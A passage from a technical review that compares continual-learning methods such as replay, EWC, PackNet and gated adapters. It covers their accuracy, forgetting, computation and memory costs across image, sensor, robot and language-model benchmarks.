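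Plain replay did worse than EWC and MAS on the standard network, but overfitting seems to explain much of this. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, raised plain replay from 37.3% to 45.8%. EWC stayed at about 42%, MAS rose to 49.0% and PackNet reached 54.3%. A replay score without dropout therefore understates what a small buffer can do, and whether replay beat EWC depended on dropout, an ordinary training choice unrelated to continual learning.

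PackNet's biggest lead came on eight very different tasks, ranging from flowers, birds and cars to letters and house numbers. It reached 64.9% accuracy, compared with 45.7% for MAS, the best penalty method, and 30.6% for Learning without Forgetting. On ten groups of wild species, PackNet scored 60.6% and MAS 54.6%. These results support isolation over penalties when the tasks differ a lot. De Lange and colleagues left replay out of both tests because their replay methods had no rule for dividing a buffer among tasks of very unequal size.

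None of these scores accounts for training time. De Lange and colleagues found that EWC took 1.1 times as long as the fastest method, while PackNet took 2.7 times as long and iCaRL 5.6 times, though they warn that such figures depend heavily on the implementation.

### What a diagonal score can hide

EWC scored 14 points lower on the wide network than on the small one, and it declined similarly in the other two task orders. Overfitting may be one cause, since De Lange and colleagues noticed it in several of their models. EWC's importance scores may also describe large layers poorly, and Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026) work out how poorly in *Layers Matter*.

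Take two layers with four weights each, and let a, b, c and d be the changes in those weights during later training. Suppose the old loss rises by

½(a² + b² + c² + d²) for the first layer, and ½(a + b + c + d)² for the second.

Taken individually, every weight in both layers has a curvature of 1. EWC stores only these individual values, so it gives both layers the same penalty, ½(a² + b² + c² + d²). If every weight increases by 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 for both layers, but the old loss rises by 0.5 for the first layer and by 2 for the second. The diagonal penalty can also overestimate the damage. Changes of +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5 in the second layer leave the old loss unchanged but incur the same penalty of 0.5, which reduces plasticity without protecting the old task.

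EWC misses a layer's top eigenvalue, which is its curvature in the steepest direction. This is 1 in the first layer and 4 in the second. Moser and colleagues prove that the top eigenvalue of a layer with n weights can be anywhere from 1 to n times the average of the diagonal. It reaches n times the average when all the curvature lies along a single direction.

Moser and colleagues then assume that weights in different layers don't interact. Under that assumption, and for small changes,

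forgetting ≤ ½ Σ s_ℓ × (distance moved by layer ℓ)²,

where s_ℓ is the top eigenvalue of layer ℓ. If each layer has a single penalty strength, the bound suggests making it proportional to s_ℓ. To measure s_ℓ, they start with a random direction and repeatedly multiply it by the layer's Hessian, which turns it towards the steepest one. In ResNet-50, the value was 3,167 in the first main stage and 24 in the final layer.

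The assumption is rough. When Moser and colleagues used the weight changes from an actual second task, the curvature within layers accounted for 71% of the total predicted by the full Hessian in ResNet-18 and 50% in ResNet-50. The bound was hundreds of times too high. The bound may still be useful for ranking the layers, but it can't be used to predict how much a network will forget.

### A penalty that changes with depth

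The simplest version of their method leaves EWC's scores alone and multiplies them by a strength that changes with depth:

λ_ℓ = c / α^(ℓ−1).

At α = 1 this is ordinary EWC. At α = 2 each layer gets half the protection of the one before, so the sixth layer gets 1/32 as much as the first. Early layers get the most protection because they had the largest curvature in several of the pretrained networks.

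On Split CIFAR-100, with a six-layer network trained from scratch, the best such schedule raised EWC's accuracy from 57.2% to 59.8%. The gain is uncertain because there were only three runs, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 2.3 points. The theory also doesn't seem to explain the gain, since forgetting increased as the later layers became freer, and accuracy rose because the network learned new tasks better. On ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the depth schedule did slightly worse than ordinary EWC.

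Setting the strengths directly from the measured curvature did even worse. On ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 45.3% to 33.0%, probably in part because the most curved stage got 134 times the protection of the final layer. Taking square roots, which reduces the ratio of 134 to about 12, worked better. When Moser and colleagues also repeated the measurement after every task, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 55.5% to 58.9% and its forgetting fell from 6.2 to 3.0 points, but ResNet-50 showed no clear gain. Repeating the measurement added about 15% to the training time.

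A related schedule, which lets later layers learn faster, raised a pretrained vision transformer's accuracy from 91.4% to 91.8%. Accuracy rose in all five task orders, even though this model's curvature was largest in the eleventh of its twelve blocks, where the schedule allows nearly the most change. Layers do seem to need different amounts of protection, but the top eigenvalue has so far been an unreliable guide to how much.

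### Replay against penalties at equal storage

Moser and colleagues also compared EWC with replay on the same ten tasks. Each replay step combined equal numbers of new and stored images. The high EWC scores suggest that the model received the task identity, since ordinary EWC without it got only 8% on a ten-task split of these photographs.

| Final accuracy, Split CIFAR-100 | Six-layer network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
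|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, 500 images | 44.1% | 65.8% | 62.0% |
| Replay, 2,000 images | 44.3% | 72.5% | 68.4% |
| Replay, 6,200 images | 49.3% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| EWC, same strength in every layer | 57.2% | 55.5% | 45.3% |
| EWC, best depth schedule | 59.8% | 54.2% | 43.1% |
| Replay of 500 images plus EWC | 57.4% | 59.3% | 50.5% |

The largest replay buffer holds 6,200 images and takes 19 megabytes, about the same as the old weights and scores that EWC stores for the six-layer network. With that buffer, ordinary EWC beat replay by eight points, and the depth schedule beat replay by more than ten.

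On the ResNets, EWC gets more storage than replay. ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights, so an EWC anchor takes about 90 megabytes, while 500 uncompressed photographs take 1.5. Replay still scored ten points higher on ResNet-18 and almost 17 points higher on ResNet-50, where it used less than a hundredth of EWC's storage. EWC also had the advantage of being scored at the best of several penalty strengths.

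Moser and colleagues don't explain why the ranking reversed. Network size may be one reason. EWC also did best on De Lange and colleagues' smallest network, where it beat both plain replay and iCaRL, but it lost to both on the wide one. The batch normalization in ResNets may also matter, because a weight penalty doesn't stop its running averages from drifting, whereas replay keeps updating them with old images. Neither explanation depends on how much computation the methods need.

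Combining EWC with replay, as in the last row, never clearly beat the better of the two methods alone, although Moser and colleagues present the combination as evidence that the two approaches work well together. On the ResNets, adding EWC to a 500-image buffer lowered accuracy by 6.5 and 11.5 points. On the six-layer network, the combination easily beat replay but scored no better than EWC alone. However, they tried only one penalty setting for the combination, and a weaker penalty might have reduced the ResNets' accuracy less.

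### When the network is already well trained

All these networks were small or had limited pretraining. With a larger pretrained model, a replay method can do worse than no protection against forgetting. Moser and colleagues list results for a vision transformer with 86 million weights, trained first on the large ImageNet-21k dataset and then on the ten tasks of Split CIFAR-100, in the class-incremental setting. Without protection, its final accuracy was 88.9%. EWC reached 89.3% and joint training 93.2%. DER++, a replay method that stores the network's old outputs with each example and trains on both, reached 84.5%.

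The gap was wider when the same model was pretrained on unlabelled images. The unprotected model scored 81.5%, EWC 81.6% and DER++ 63.6%. EWC beat replay in both comparisons, but it beat the unprotected model by less than half a point, so the penalty contributed little to its lead over replay. The pretrained features already separated most of the classes. Slow training probably helped too, since the experiments follow the protocol of SLCA, a method that trains the pretrained layers at a tenth of the final layer's learning rate.

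In *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition*, Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with wearable sensors. They trained networks to recognize activities such as walking and sitting from motion signals. Each task covered the same activities in a different person, so the setting is domain-incremental. Their network had 7.4 million weights and had already been trained on data from 51 other people.

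Their own method freezes this network and adds a gate after each of its four blocks. Each gate uses the channels' average strengths in the current signal to compute a number between 0 and 1 for every channel, then multiplies the channel by that number. The gates can weaken existing features but can't create new ones. Training updates only the gates and the final layer, which make up about 2.5% of the parameters and are shared across all the people. The table shows final accuracy on four datasets, averaged over different orders of the people.

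| | PAMAP2 | DSA | UCI-HAR | RealWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 8 | 30 | 15 |
| No protection | 56.7% | 68.7% | 75.6% | 51.4% |
| EWC | 66.2% | 68.5% | 76.2% | 56.4% |
| Frozen network, new final layer only | 76.5% | 75.7% | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| Frozen network with shared gates | 77.7% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 65.6% |
| Separate gates for each person, identity given | 78.9% | 80.1% | 82.9% | 66.8% |
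| Shared gates with replay | 84.3% | 85.7% | 85.0% | 71.8% |
| DER++, whole network | 90.1% | 94.1% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Joint training | 92.8% | 97.4% | 94.1% | 79.9% |

DER++ came within four points of joint training's accuracy on every dataset and beat the gates by 10 to 15 points. It needed 500 stored signal segments, which take 2 to 17 megabytes depending on the dataset. EWC's anchor for this network takes about 60 megabytes, and EWC did no better than an unprotected network on two of the four datasets.

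Most of the gated method's advantage over EWC comes from freezing the network. Training only a new final layer gave 76.5% accuracy on PAMAP2, and adding the gates raised this by 1.2 points. Freezing also made training faster, with each step taking 60% as long as when the whole network was trained.

Separate gates for each person come closer to true isolation, but accuracy on earlier people in PAMAP2 still fell by about 12 points. All the people share the final layer, which keeps changing. HAT did worse on that dataset, with 67.8% accuracy and 28.5 points of forgetting. Its masks should prevent nearly all forgetting when the system applies the right mask, so this result is weak evidence about how well isolation works when the person is known.

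When the gates were combined with replay, which reduces forgetting of earlier people, freezing the network mainly made it worse at learning new ones. On PAMAP2, the combination lost 6.1 points to forgetting and DER++ lost 6.3, but the combination finished six points lower because it learned each new person less well.

### Robots, where isolation does best

Isolation beats replay most clearly in *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm learns a series of manipulation tasks by reinforcement learning, using rewards rather than correct answers. PackNet did best and EWC came second. Both replay methods did poorly. One of them, Perfect Memory, keeps all past experience, so a larger buffer wouldn't have helped.

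Joint training on all the tasks also scored below PackNet and about the same as EWC. In the image experiments, joint training was close to an upper limit on accuracy, and replay did well because it approximated joint training. If learning the robot tasks together is itself difficult, replay loses that advantage. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025) lists interference between tasks among the main problems for such agents, along with the general instability of deep reinforcement learning. PackNet avoids interference with the old tasks by freezing their weights.

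Replay sometimes works in reinforcement learning. The agents in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* forgot only slightly more with a small buffer than with much larger ones. Replay's poor result in Continual World may therefore depend on the tasks or on how the learning algorithm uses old experience.

PackNet's win also came under favourable conditions. The benchmark supplies the task identity at test time, and PackNet must be given the number of tasks in advance to divide up the network. In the longer version, the second ten tasks repeat the first ten. PackNet can't detect the repeats, so it used new weights for each one, and its performance fell. It took only 15% longer than plain fine-tuning, so speed was not the problem.

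*LIBERO* (2023) extends this kind of test to more robot tasks, in suites of ten. It tests EWC and PackNet with several network architectures and tracks the success rate on every task as training moves on to the next. This distinguishes forgetting a task from never learning it, which matters for methods that hold many weights in place. Varying the architecture is also useful because EWC's ranking against replay changed so much between the six-layer network and the ResNets.

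Newer robots often start from pretrained policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) still counts continual adaptation among the field's fundamental challenges. Adapting a robot means finding out which of its skills transfer to a new object, room or body, how much more practice it needs, and whether that practice damages its earlier skills. Each attempt takes time, equipment and often human help, and a failed one can break something. These demands would remain even if training took no computation. Pretraining also doesn't settle which remedy a robot should use, since the pretrained vision transformer hardly needed protection while the pretrained sensor network forgot heavily without replay.

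## Experiments that charge each method for its computation

The scores so far come from tests that pause the data stream until training finishes. Two benchmarks from 2023 instead account for each method's computation, one by skipping more data for methods that compute more and the other by limiting training steps.

### Predicting 39 million photographs in order

Ghunaim and colleagues used CLOC, a collection of 39 million photographs sorted by date. The model has to predict which of 712 locations each one comes from. The mix of photographs drifts over time, with no marked task boundaries. The model is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and each step of the test runs as follows:

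1. A batch of 128 new photographs arrives.
2. The latest finished version of the model predicts their locations.
3. The correct labels arrive, and the predictions count towards the average online accuracy.
4. If the method is free, it starts training on the 128 new photographs and 128 more from a replay buffer. If it is still busy with an earlier batch, it skips this one.

About 287,000 batches remained after the researchers set some photographs aside for tuning and separate tests. Plain replay has a relative complexity of 1 by definition, so it trains on all of them. The table shows how a method with a relative complexity of 2 handles the first five batches.

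| Batch to predict | Plain replay has trained on | The slower method has trained on | What the slower method does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | nothing | starts training on batch 1 |
| 2 | 1 | nothing | is still training, so it skips batch 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1 | starts training on batch 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | is still training, so it skips batch 4 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3 | starts training on batch 5 |

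The slower method learns from half the data, and at each prediction, the newest batch it has learned from is two or three steps old instead of one.

Two of the tested methods add penalties. Learning without Forgetting penalises changes to the model's outputs, and RWalk penalises changes to important weights. The others modify replay or the training schedule. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACE, which changes the loss on new images so that learning a new class disturbs the old ones less. PoLRS trains three copies of the model to adjust the learning rate, while MIR and GSS use extra computation to choose which examples to replay or store.

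| Method | Relative complexity | Online accuracy, buffer of 10,000 | Buffer of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 1 | 18.09% | 20.27% |
| ACE | 1 | 17.53% | 19.42% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 4/3 | 16.87% | 18.69% |
| RWalk | 2 | 14.60% | 16.07% |
| PoLRS | 3 | 12.40% | 13.59% |
| MIR | 5/2 | 11.37% | 11.89% |
| GSS | 6 | 8.01% | 9.10% |

Accuracy mostly falls as relative complexity rises. RWalk with 40,000 stored photographs was less accurate than plain replay with 10,000. But the two least accurate methods were elaborate forms of replay, so weight penalties aren't the only methods that need heavy computation. ACE was also less accurate than plain replay, even though it skipped no batches.

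Online accuracy mainly rewards quick adaptation, so it can miss better retention. On held-out photographs from earlier in the stream, however, every method finished within 1.1 points of plain replay, so any advantage the penalties had in retention was small. Ghunaim and colleagues warn that photographs close together in time may resemble each other, which could favour replay.

### Missed batches or a weak method?

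RWalk might have lost because it missed half the batches, or because its penalty didn't help much. Ghunaim and colleagues ran two controls that are relevant to these explanations.

One experiment slowed replay down to match the speed of each method it was compared with. In the comparison with RWalk, replay took two gradient steps on one batch and skipped the next, so both methods learned from the same amount of new data with the same delay. Replay still performed better than RWalk, and it also outperformed every other method.

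The other control slowed the stream until each method could train on every batch. RWalk then beat plain replay, but used twice the computation. When replay made two gradient steps per batch instead of one, it beat RWalk by a wide margin. The result was the same on small photographs, with ten new and ten stored images per step and a buffer of only 100 images.

| Online accuracy, slow stream | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
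|---|---|---|
| Plain replay, one step per batch | 51.6% | 13.6% |
| RWalk | 51.2% | 14.6% |
| Replay with RWalk's computation | 56.7% | 16.4% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 52.5% | 15.1% |
| Replay with the same computation as Learning without Forgetting | 54.1% | 14.8% |

Learning without Forgetting slightly outperformed extra replay steps on CIFAR-100. In the other comparisons, the extra steps worked better than either penalty for the same amount of computation. The conclusion about RWalk depends on whether RWalk really needs twice as much computation as replay.

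### Why RWalk costs double

The doubling can't come from the penalty's own arithmetic. With 256 images per step, a penalty with running importance scores adds about 0.5% to the operations in a dense network, and less in a convolutional one such as ResNet-50.

Ghunaim and colleagues attribute the added computation to extra passes through the network at every gradient step, but don't specify what these passes are. A second forward and backward pass over the whole batch would exactly double the computation. The extra passes probably update the importance scores, which depend on the gradient of the prediction loss alone, whereas an ordinary training step produces the gradient of that loss plus the penalty.

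If so, the second pass is avoidable. The program already has the penalty's gradient for each weight and can subtract it from the total gradient. Chaudhry and colleagues designed RWalk to collect its scores during ordinary training. Without the extra pass, RWalk with replay would have a relative complexity of about 1 and would skip none of the stream. The fair comparison would then be with plain replay taking one step per batch, which RWalk beat on the slow photograph stream. This is an inference from operation counts and needs testing.

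A later experiment by Arockiaraj and colleagues supports this. They reran several of these methods with three computing budgets and found the same ratios of computation between methods, so RWalk on the medium budget and plain replay on the low budget both trained on one batch in six.

| Online accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CLEAR-10 | CLEAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, medium budget (one batch in three) | 61.2% | 25.0% | 80.7% | 66.9% |
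| RWalk, medium budget (one batch in six) | 54.1% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 51.9% |
| Replay, low budget (one batch in six) | 54.0% | 19.4% | 69.1% | 52.2% |

The two CLEAR datasets track how the appearance of objects in photographs changes over time. On these and CIFAR-10, RWalk trailed replay by 7 to 15 points at equal budgets, but the gap disappeared when both methods trained equally often. Missed updates therefore explain the whole gap on three of the four datasets, and the penalty itself made no difference. On CIFAR-100, the penalty did hurt performance. Learning without Forgetting also failed there, scoring 9.9% at the highest budget compared with replay's 28.6%.

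### A fixed number of training steps

The other 2023 benchmark, *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues), let every method store all the data it had seen but limited how much it could train on. No method had to skip data.

The experiments used two large datasets. In ImageNet2K, a network already trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet learns 1,000 more from 1.2 million photographs, which arrive in 20 portions of 60,000. The new classes come either shuffled together or a few at a time. The other dataset, Continual Google Landmarks V2, contains 580,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks, which arrive in order of date in portions of 29,000. The budget is 400 training iterations for each portion of ImageNet2K and 100 for each portion of landmarks, with 1,500 images per iteration. After five portions of ImageNet2K, for instance, 1.5 million images are stored,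 and the budget covers 600,000 of them, or 40%.

The baseline draws its batches from everything in storage, either at random or with equal numbers from each class. Prabhu and colleagues tried adding the main components of published replay systems: more sophisticated ways of choosing examples, distillation losses that keep the outputs close to an older model's, and corrections to the final layer. When a component needed extra computation, the model trained for fewer iterations. None of the components consistently beat the baseline. Choosing examples by clustering, which left only 200 iterations for training on ImageNet2K, did much worse than drawing them at random. The table shows one of the best distillation losses.

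| Average accuracy | Baseline | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet2K, new classes shuffled | 55.9% | 54.9% |
| ImageNet2K, new classes a few at a time | 64.9% | 64.0% |
| Landmarks | 35.7% | 26.4% |

On the landmarks, the final gap fell from 11.4 points with a budget of 40 iterations to 3.9 points with 400, so a shortage of computation seems to cause much of distillation's problem.

However, Prabhu and colleagues slightly overcounted the computation that distillation uses. They assume that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, so an ordinary iteration takes three units. An iteration with distillation takes four, because it adds a forward pass through the old model. The computation for 400 ordinary iterations is therefore enough for 300 with distillation, but they allowed only 267. The 33 missing iterations are unlikely to explain a nine-point gap on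 the landmarks, though they could explain part of the one-point gaps on ImageNet2K.

They justify unlimited storage by its low price. Storing the CLEAR data in Google's cloud costs a few cents, at 2 cents per gigabyte per month, while training on it for 300,000 iterations costs about $100, with a graphics processor at $3 an hour. The gap is smaller for their own, larger data. They estimate that storing 400 gigabytes costs $10 a month and a training run costs $35, so four months of storage costs more than the run. Cloud prices are also of little relevance to a device with a fixed amount of memory.

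This benchmark contains no weight penalty. Prabhu and colleagues also left out most isolation methods, because many need the task identity at test time and others work only when every task brings its own classes. As a partial substitute, they froze the network and trained only its final layer. This takes a third of the computation of full training, so the final layer got three times as many iterations. On the landmarks, the gap to full training was 23.7 points with an ImageNet-pretrained network and 9.5 points with a network that had also learned from a billion Instagram images. The final layer still trained on stored images, so this was also a form of replay.

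A direct test of a replay-free penalty would have been easy to add. One sampling strategy used only the newest portion of data, and the model trained this way completely forgot the original ImageNet classes. Adding EWC's penalty to this strategy would have required about 0.04% more computation per iteration, plus a short Fisher calculation after each portion. The method could still have run its full 400 iterations, enough for ten passes through each portion of ImageNet2K.

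### What a penalty would cost without replay

Ghunaim and colleagues tested penalties only as additions to replay, since every method in their experiment also trained on 128 stored photographs at each step. The experiment therefore doesn't show how penalties perform without replay. *Adaptive Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (Smith, Valkov and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless cites it as evidence that penalties without replay are impractical when computation is limited, and gives this as a reason for not making them a main comparison.

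Dropping the stored photographs halves the batch, which halves the computation for the ordinary passes. The middle column of the table repeats the experiment's computation figures, except for the EWC entry. That entry and the whole right-hand column are inferences from the operation counts.

| Relative complexity | With replay | Without replay (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 0.5 |
| EWC, one combined penalty | about 1.00 (estimated) | about 0.50 |
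| Learning without Forgetting | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| RWalk, with its extra pass | 2 | 1 |

Measurements by Caccia and colleagues support the starting figure. They counted all the operations in a single training run, using ten new images per step and, with replay, ten stored ones as well. Training without replay took about half as many operations as training with it on all three datasets. The counts were 8 trillion without replay and 17 trillion with it on CIFAR-10, 9 and 17 trillion on CIFAR-100, and 59 and 118 trillion on a set of larger images.

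By this estimate, all three penalties, including RWalk with its extra pass, would have kept up with the photograph stream if they had replaced replay. EWC would have used only half the available computing time. Ghunaim and colleagues also ran the test with the stream twice as fast, so that plain replay could train on only every other batch. EWC without replay would have trained on every batch. A penalty that needs little computation has its best chance against replay in this faster test, but the methods tested didn't include one.

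A method with time to spare could also train twice on each new batch. Caccia and colleagues found that about twice as much training raised final accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.7% to 72.9%. Those images were in random order, and on an ordered stream, extra steps on new data might also increase forgetting.

Replay can also have a relative complexity below 1. Smith and colleagues kept the batch the same size by replacing half of its new examples with old ones. They tested this on six sets of images in different styles, such as photographs, paintings and sketches, learned one after another. Plain training took 34.2% of the time needed to retrain on everything, and this kind of replay took 34.6%. Replay closed 70% of the gap in test loss between the original model and full retraining, while plain training closed 45%, even though replay used half as many new images per step. A penalty's low computation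 is therefore an advantage over the usual form of replay, but not over every form.

Some researchers give reasons other than speed for leaving replay-free methods out of these tests. Caccia and colleagues, who measured computation carefully, compared only replay methods because earlier studies had found them more accurate on online streams. One of those methods, iCaRL, used 294 trillion operations on CIFAR-100, 17 times as many as plain replay, because it had to recompute the average features of its stored examples at every evaluation.

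### Budgeted tests since 2025

*Budgeted Online Continual Learning by Adaptive Layer Freezing and Frequency-based Sampling* (Seo, Koh and Choi, 2025) compares methods by their total operations and total bytes, including stored examples, saved outputs and extra copies of the model. Counting memory could make weight penalties compare better with replay. The buffer of 40,000 photographs in the streaming test would take about 6 gigabytes uncompressed at 224 by 224 pixels, while an EWC anchor for ResNet-50 takes about 0.2 gigabytes.

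Their own method, aL-SAR, still uses replay but saves computation by freezing some layers during training. In the rerun by Arockiaraj and colleagues, it reached 80.6% on CLEAR-10 with the low budget, compared with 69.1% for plain replay. With the high budget, plain replay scored slightly higher, at 85.3% compared with 84.7%. The 2023 finding that no method beats simple replay on a limited computation budget therefore doesn't hold for methods that reduce the computation in each step.

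Another way to keep up is to divide the work among several processors. *Ferret* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2025) does this with a pipeline, training different parts of the network at the same time and correcting for gradients that arrive out of date. Extra processors could help a penalty method as well as replay.

Alssum, Hammoud and colleagues (December 2025), in *Forget Less, Retain More*, add a term to the loss that rewards confident predictions on each image and a spread of predictions across all the classes. The term uses only the model's outputs, so it takes very little computation. To test it on a reduced budget, they cut training on CIFAR-100 from 50 passes per task to 10. With 1,000 stored images, adding the term to replay raised accuracy from 26.8% to 35.7%.

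This is a real gain, but it again comes from an addition to replay. The study also tried adding EWC and SI, and neither generally improved accuracy. EWC nearly halved the accuracy of two stronger replay methods. But Alssum and colleagues describe using the same weight of 0.5 for every extra term, so the EWC result may reflect a poorly chosen weight.

The November 2026 study by Arockiaraj and colleagues comes closest to comparing replay-free methods at equal computation. Its three budgets allow one, two or three forward passes over each new batch. Three forward passes take as much computation as one ordinary training step on new images alone, so even on the high budget plain replay has to skip every other batch. A weight penalty without replay would train on every batch on the high budget and, by the estimate above, on two in three on the medium budget and one in three on the low one. This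 study doesn't make that comparison either. Its figures for the relative computation of RWalk and Learning without Forgetting match those of Ghunaim and colleagues, which implies that both methods again trained on stored images.

A separate set of experiments in the study does include a penalty method, EWC++, which is a version of EWC that keeps a running average of its importance scores. Each method gets one training pass per new batch, replay methods can store 500 images, and the model is a pretrained vision transformer. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-100, where new classes keep arriving, and on CORe50, where the objects stay the same but the surroundings and viewpoints change.

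| Final accuracy | CIFAR-100, class-incremental | CORe50, domain-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 44.9% | 85.9% |
| EWC++ | 10.6% | 78.7% |
| Online-LoRA, which trains low-rank adapters | 49.4% | 93.7% |
| Frozen network with running statistics | 85.6% | 93.6% |
| The same, with occasional training of the network | 87.8% | 95.5% |
| Joint training | 89.5% | 95.6% |

The main text gives the number of skipped batches for the three-budget test but not for this one, so it isn't clear whether replay had to skip batches to offset its extra computation. If it didn't, the comparison favours replay. If it did, EWC++ scored 34 points lower than replay on CIFAR-100 despite being able to train on about twice as many batches. Either way, its failure there looks like the usual difficulty with classes that never appear together. On CORe50 the gap is about the size of the standard deviation between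 EWC++ runs, which was 6.5 points.

The fourth row is also replay-free, and it needs hardly any computation. The network stays frozen, and only the final layer learns. For each new batch, the method takes the features F that the network has already computed for its predictions, along with the labels Y, and updates two running totals:

G ← G + FᵀF and C ← C + FᵀY.

The final layer's weights are then (G + λI)⁻¹C, where λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. For a frozen network, this gives the same final layer as a squared-error fit to all the data at once. As in Heckel's theorem, this works because G is the full curvature of the old loss for that layer. With the 768 features of this transformer, G has about 590,000 entries and takes 2.4 megabytes. In the three-budget test, updating the totals took about 1% of even the low budget, so the method never skipped a batch.

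Its weakness is that the features can't adapt. Arockiaraj and colleagues' full method, in the fifth row, also occasionally trains the network on a sample of recent images, which it then discards, and adjusts G and C to fit the changed features. This added about two points on both datasets in the table, and up to four points on photographs with added noise or altered contrast.

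## Accuracy and cost in language models

The budgeted image tests provide only estimates, based on operation counts, of what a weight penalty requires when it runs without replay. Researchers have measured its time and memory use directly on language models, where memory is the larger burden.

### Eight tasks in a row

In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-2 9B, an open language model with 9 billion weights, on the eight tasks of the TRACE benchmark. The tasks have little in common and include detecting the stance of Chinese texts, summarizing meetings, completing code and simplifying German. Each has 5,000 training examples. Most methods trained a single LoRA adapter of rank 256 for all the tasks, but O-LoRA used one adapter of rank 32 per task.

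The overall score is the average score across all eight tasks at the end of the sequence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Backward transfer is the change in a task's score after the model trains on later tasks.

| TRACE, Gemma-2 9B | Overall score | Just after learning | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.379 | 0.564 | −0.185 |
| MAS | 0.495 | 0.582 | −0.087 |
| SI | 0.509 | 0.572 | −0.063 |
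| EWC | 0.524 | 0.584 | −0.060 |
| Replay of 2% of old examples | 0.534 | 0.577 | −0.044 |
| Replay of 10% of old examples | 0.542 | 0.576 | −0.036 |
| O-LoRA | 0.627 | 0.648 | −0.021 |

EWC removed two thirds of the forgetting and finished 0.018 behind 10% replay, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs. It did far better here than on class-incremental image tests. One likely reason is that the prompts identify each input's task, as in task-incremental learning, where EWC also matched replay on photographs.

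O-LoRA forgot least, but most of its accuracy lead over EWC came from learning the tasks better. Of the 0.103-point gap, 0.064 was already present just after training on each task. O-LoRA's adapters also had one-eighth the rank of the shared adapter, so the experiment can't show whether it learned better because its adapters were separate or because they were smaller.

The ranking changed on MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical tasks. O-LoRA scored 0.509, the unprotected model 0.482 and EWC 0.477. Ning and colleagues had chosen EWC's penalty strength on TRACE and kept it for MedCL, where it barely reduced forgetting, so a stronger penalty might have done better. O-LoRA again forgot the least of the three, but it learned the new tasks worst.

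On TRACE with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, the score was already 0.556 without protection against forgetting, compared with 0.564 with EWC and 0.602 with O-LoRA. This time EWC prevented most of the forgetting but made the model learn new tasks less well, which cancelled most of the benefit. Neither of these experiments included ordinary replay of stored examples, so the similar scores for EWC and replay come from only one model and one benchmark.

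### Seconds and gigabytes

Ning and colleagues also timed the methods on a single A800 graphics card, with eight examples per step.

| Method | Seconds per step | Peak GPU memory | Extra calculation per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 1.70 | 30.0 GB | – |
| EWC | 1.80 | 37.3 GB | 270 s |
| MAS | 1.91 | 37.3 GB | 289 s |
| SI | 1.89 | 47.7 GB | – |
| O-LoRA | 1.78 | 21.4 GB | 2 s |

EWC slowed each step by 6% and SI by 11%. O-LoRA's memory figure isn't comparable with the others because the timing run used adapters of rank 16. That run also covered only two tasks, so it doesn't show whether O-LoRA slows down as adapters accumulate.

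EWC spent 270 seconds computing the Fisher information, enough time for 150 ordinary EWC steps. On TRACE, an average task involves training on 25,000 examples, counting repeats. At the measured speed that takes about an hour and a half, so the Fisher calculation adds roughly 5%. This extra time may be avoidable. In the continual-learning experiment in *Fishers for Free?* (2025), computing the Fisher took about 1,250 seconds. Reusing the squared gradients that the optimizer had already accumulated, much as Benzing did, took less than one second and gave similar results, provided the penalty was rescaled.

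Ning and colleagues didn't time replay, but its extra training can be estimated by assuming that the old examples are added to the new ones and are about as long. With 10% replay, the eighth task adds 3,500 old examples to its own 5,000. Averaged over the sequence, 10% replay adds 35% more training and 2% replay adds 7%. EWC adds about 11%, including computing the Fisher information, which puts it between the two replay settings, and it scores slightly below both.

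Replay has a much clearer advantage in storage. Even at 2,000 tokens each, 500 examples would take about 4 megabytes, while EWC's anchor takes 6.5 gigabytes. With images, either the buffer or the anchor could be larger, but text is so compact that the buffer is far smaller here.

### When the anchor doesn't fit

The anchor's size follows a simple formula:

storage = c × N,

where N is the number of trainable weights and c is the number of bytes stored for each. At four bytes per value, c is 8 for EWC and MAS and about 16 for SI. The rank-256 adapter has 864 million weights, which gives 6.9 gigabytes for EWC, close to the measured 6.5.

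For a model with 27 billion weights, all of them trainable, the formula gives 8 × 27 billion bytes, or 216 gigabytes. Ning and colleagues count this amount again for each task, but a single combined penalty keeps the total at 216 gigabytes, which is still more than two 80-gigabyte graphics cards can hold. But ordinary training with Adam at the same precision already takes about 432 gigabytes for this model, so anyone able to do it already has a large cluster.

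Adapters reduce the memory needed for the anchor. A rank-256 adapter on the 27-billion-weight model needs a 14.6-gigabyte anchor, and a rank-32 adapter would need an eighth of that, about 1.8 gigabytes. The 7 extra gigabytes measured on Gemma are therefore partly due to the choice of an unusually large adapter.

An anchor that doesn't fit on the graphics card can sit in the computer's main memory, but the system then has to transfer it at every step. These transfers slowed EWC from 1.80 to 5.42 seconds per step, 3.2 times as long as unprotected training, and SI to 9.16 seconds. If data arrived as fast as unprotected training could process it, EWC would train on fewer than one batch in three. This is the clearest measured case of a weight penalty becoming too slow for real-time use.

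The extra 3.6 seconds may also be more than necessary. Moving 6.5 gigabytes in that time requires only 1.8 gigabytes per second, less than a tenth of what the connection to a card like this can carry. Better code could probably remove much of the delay.

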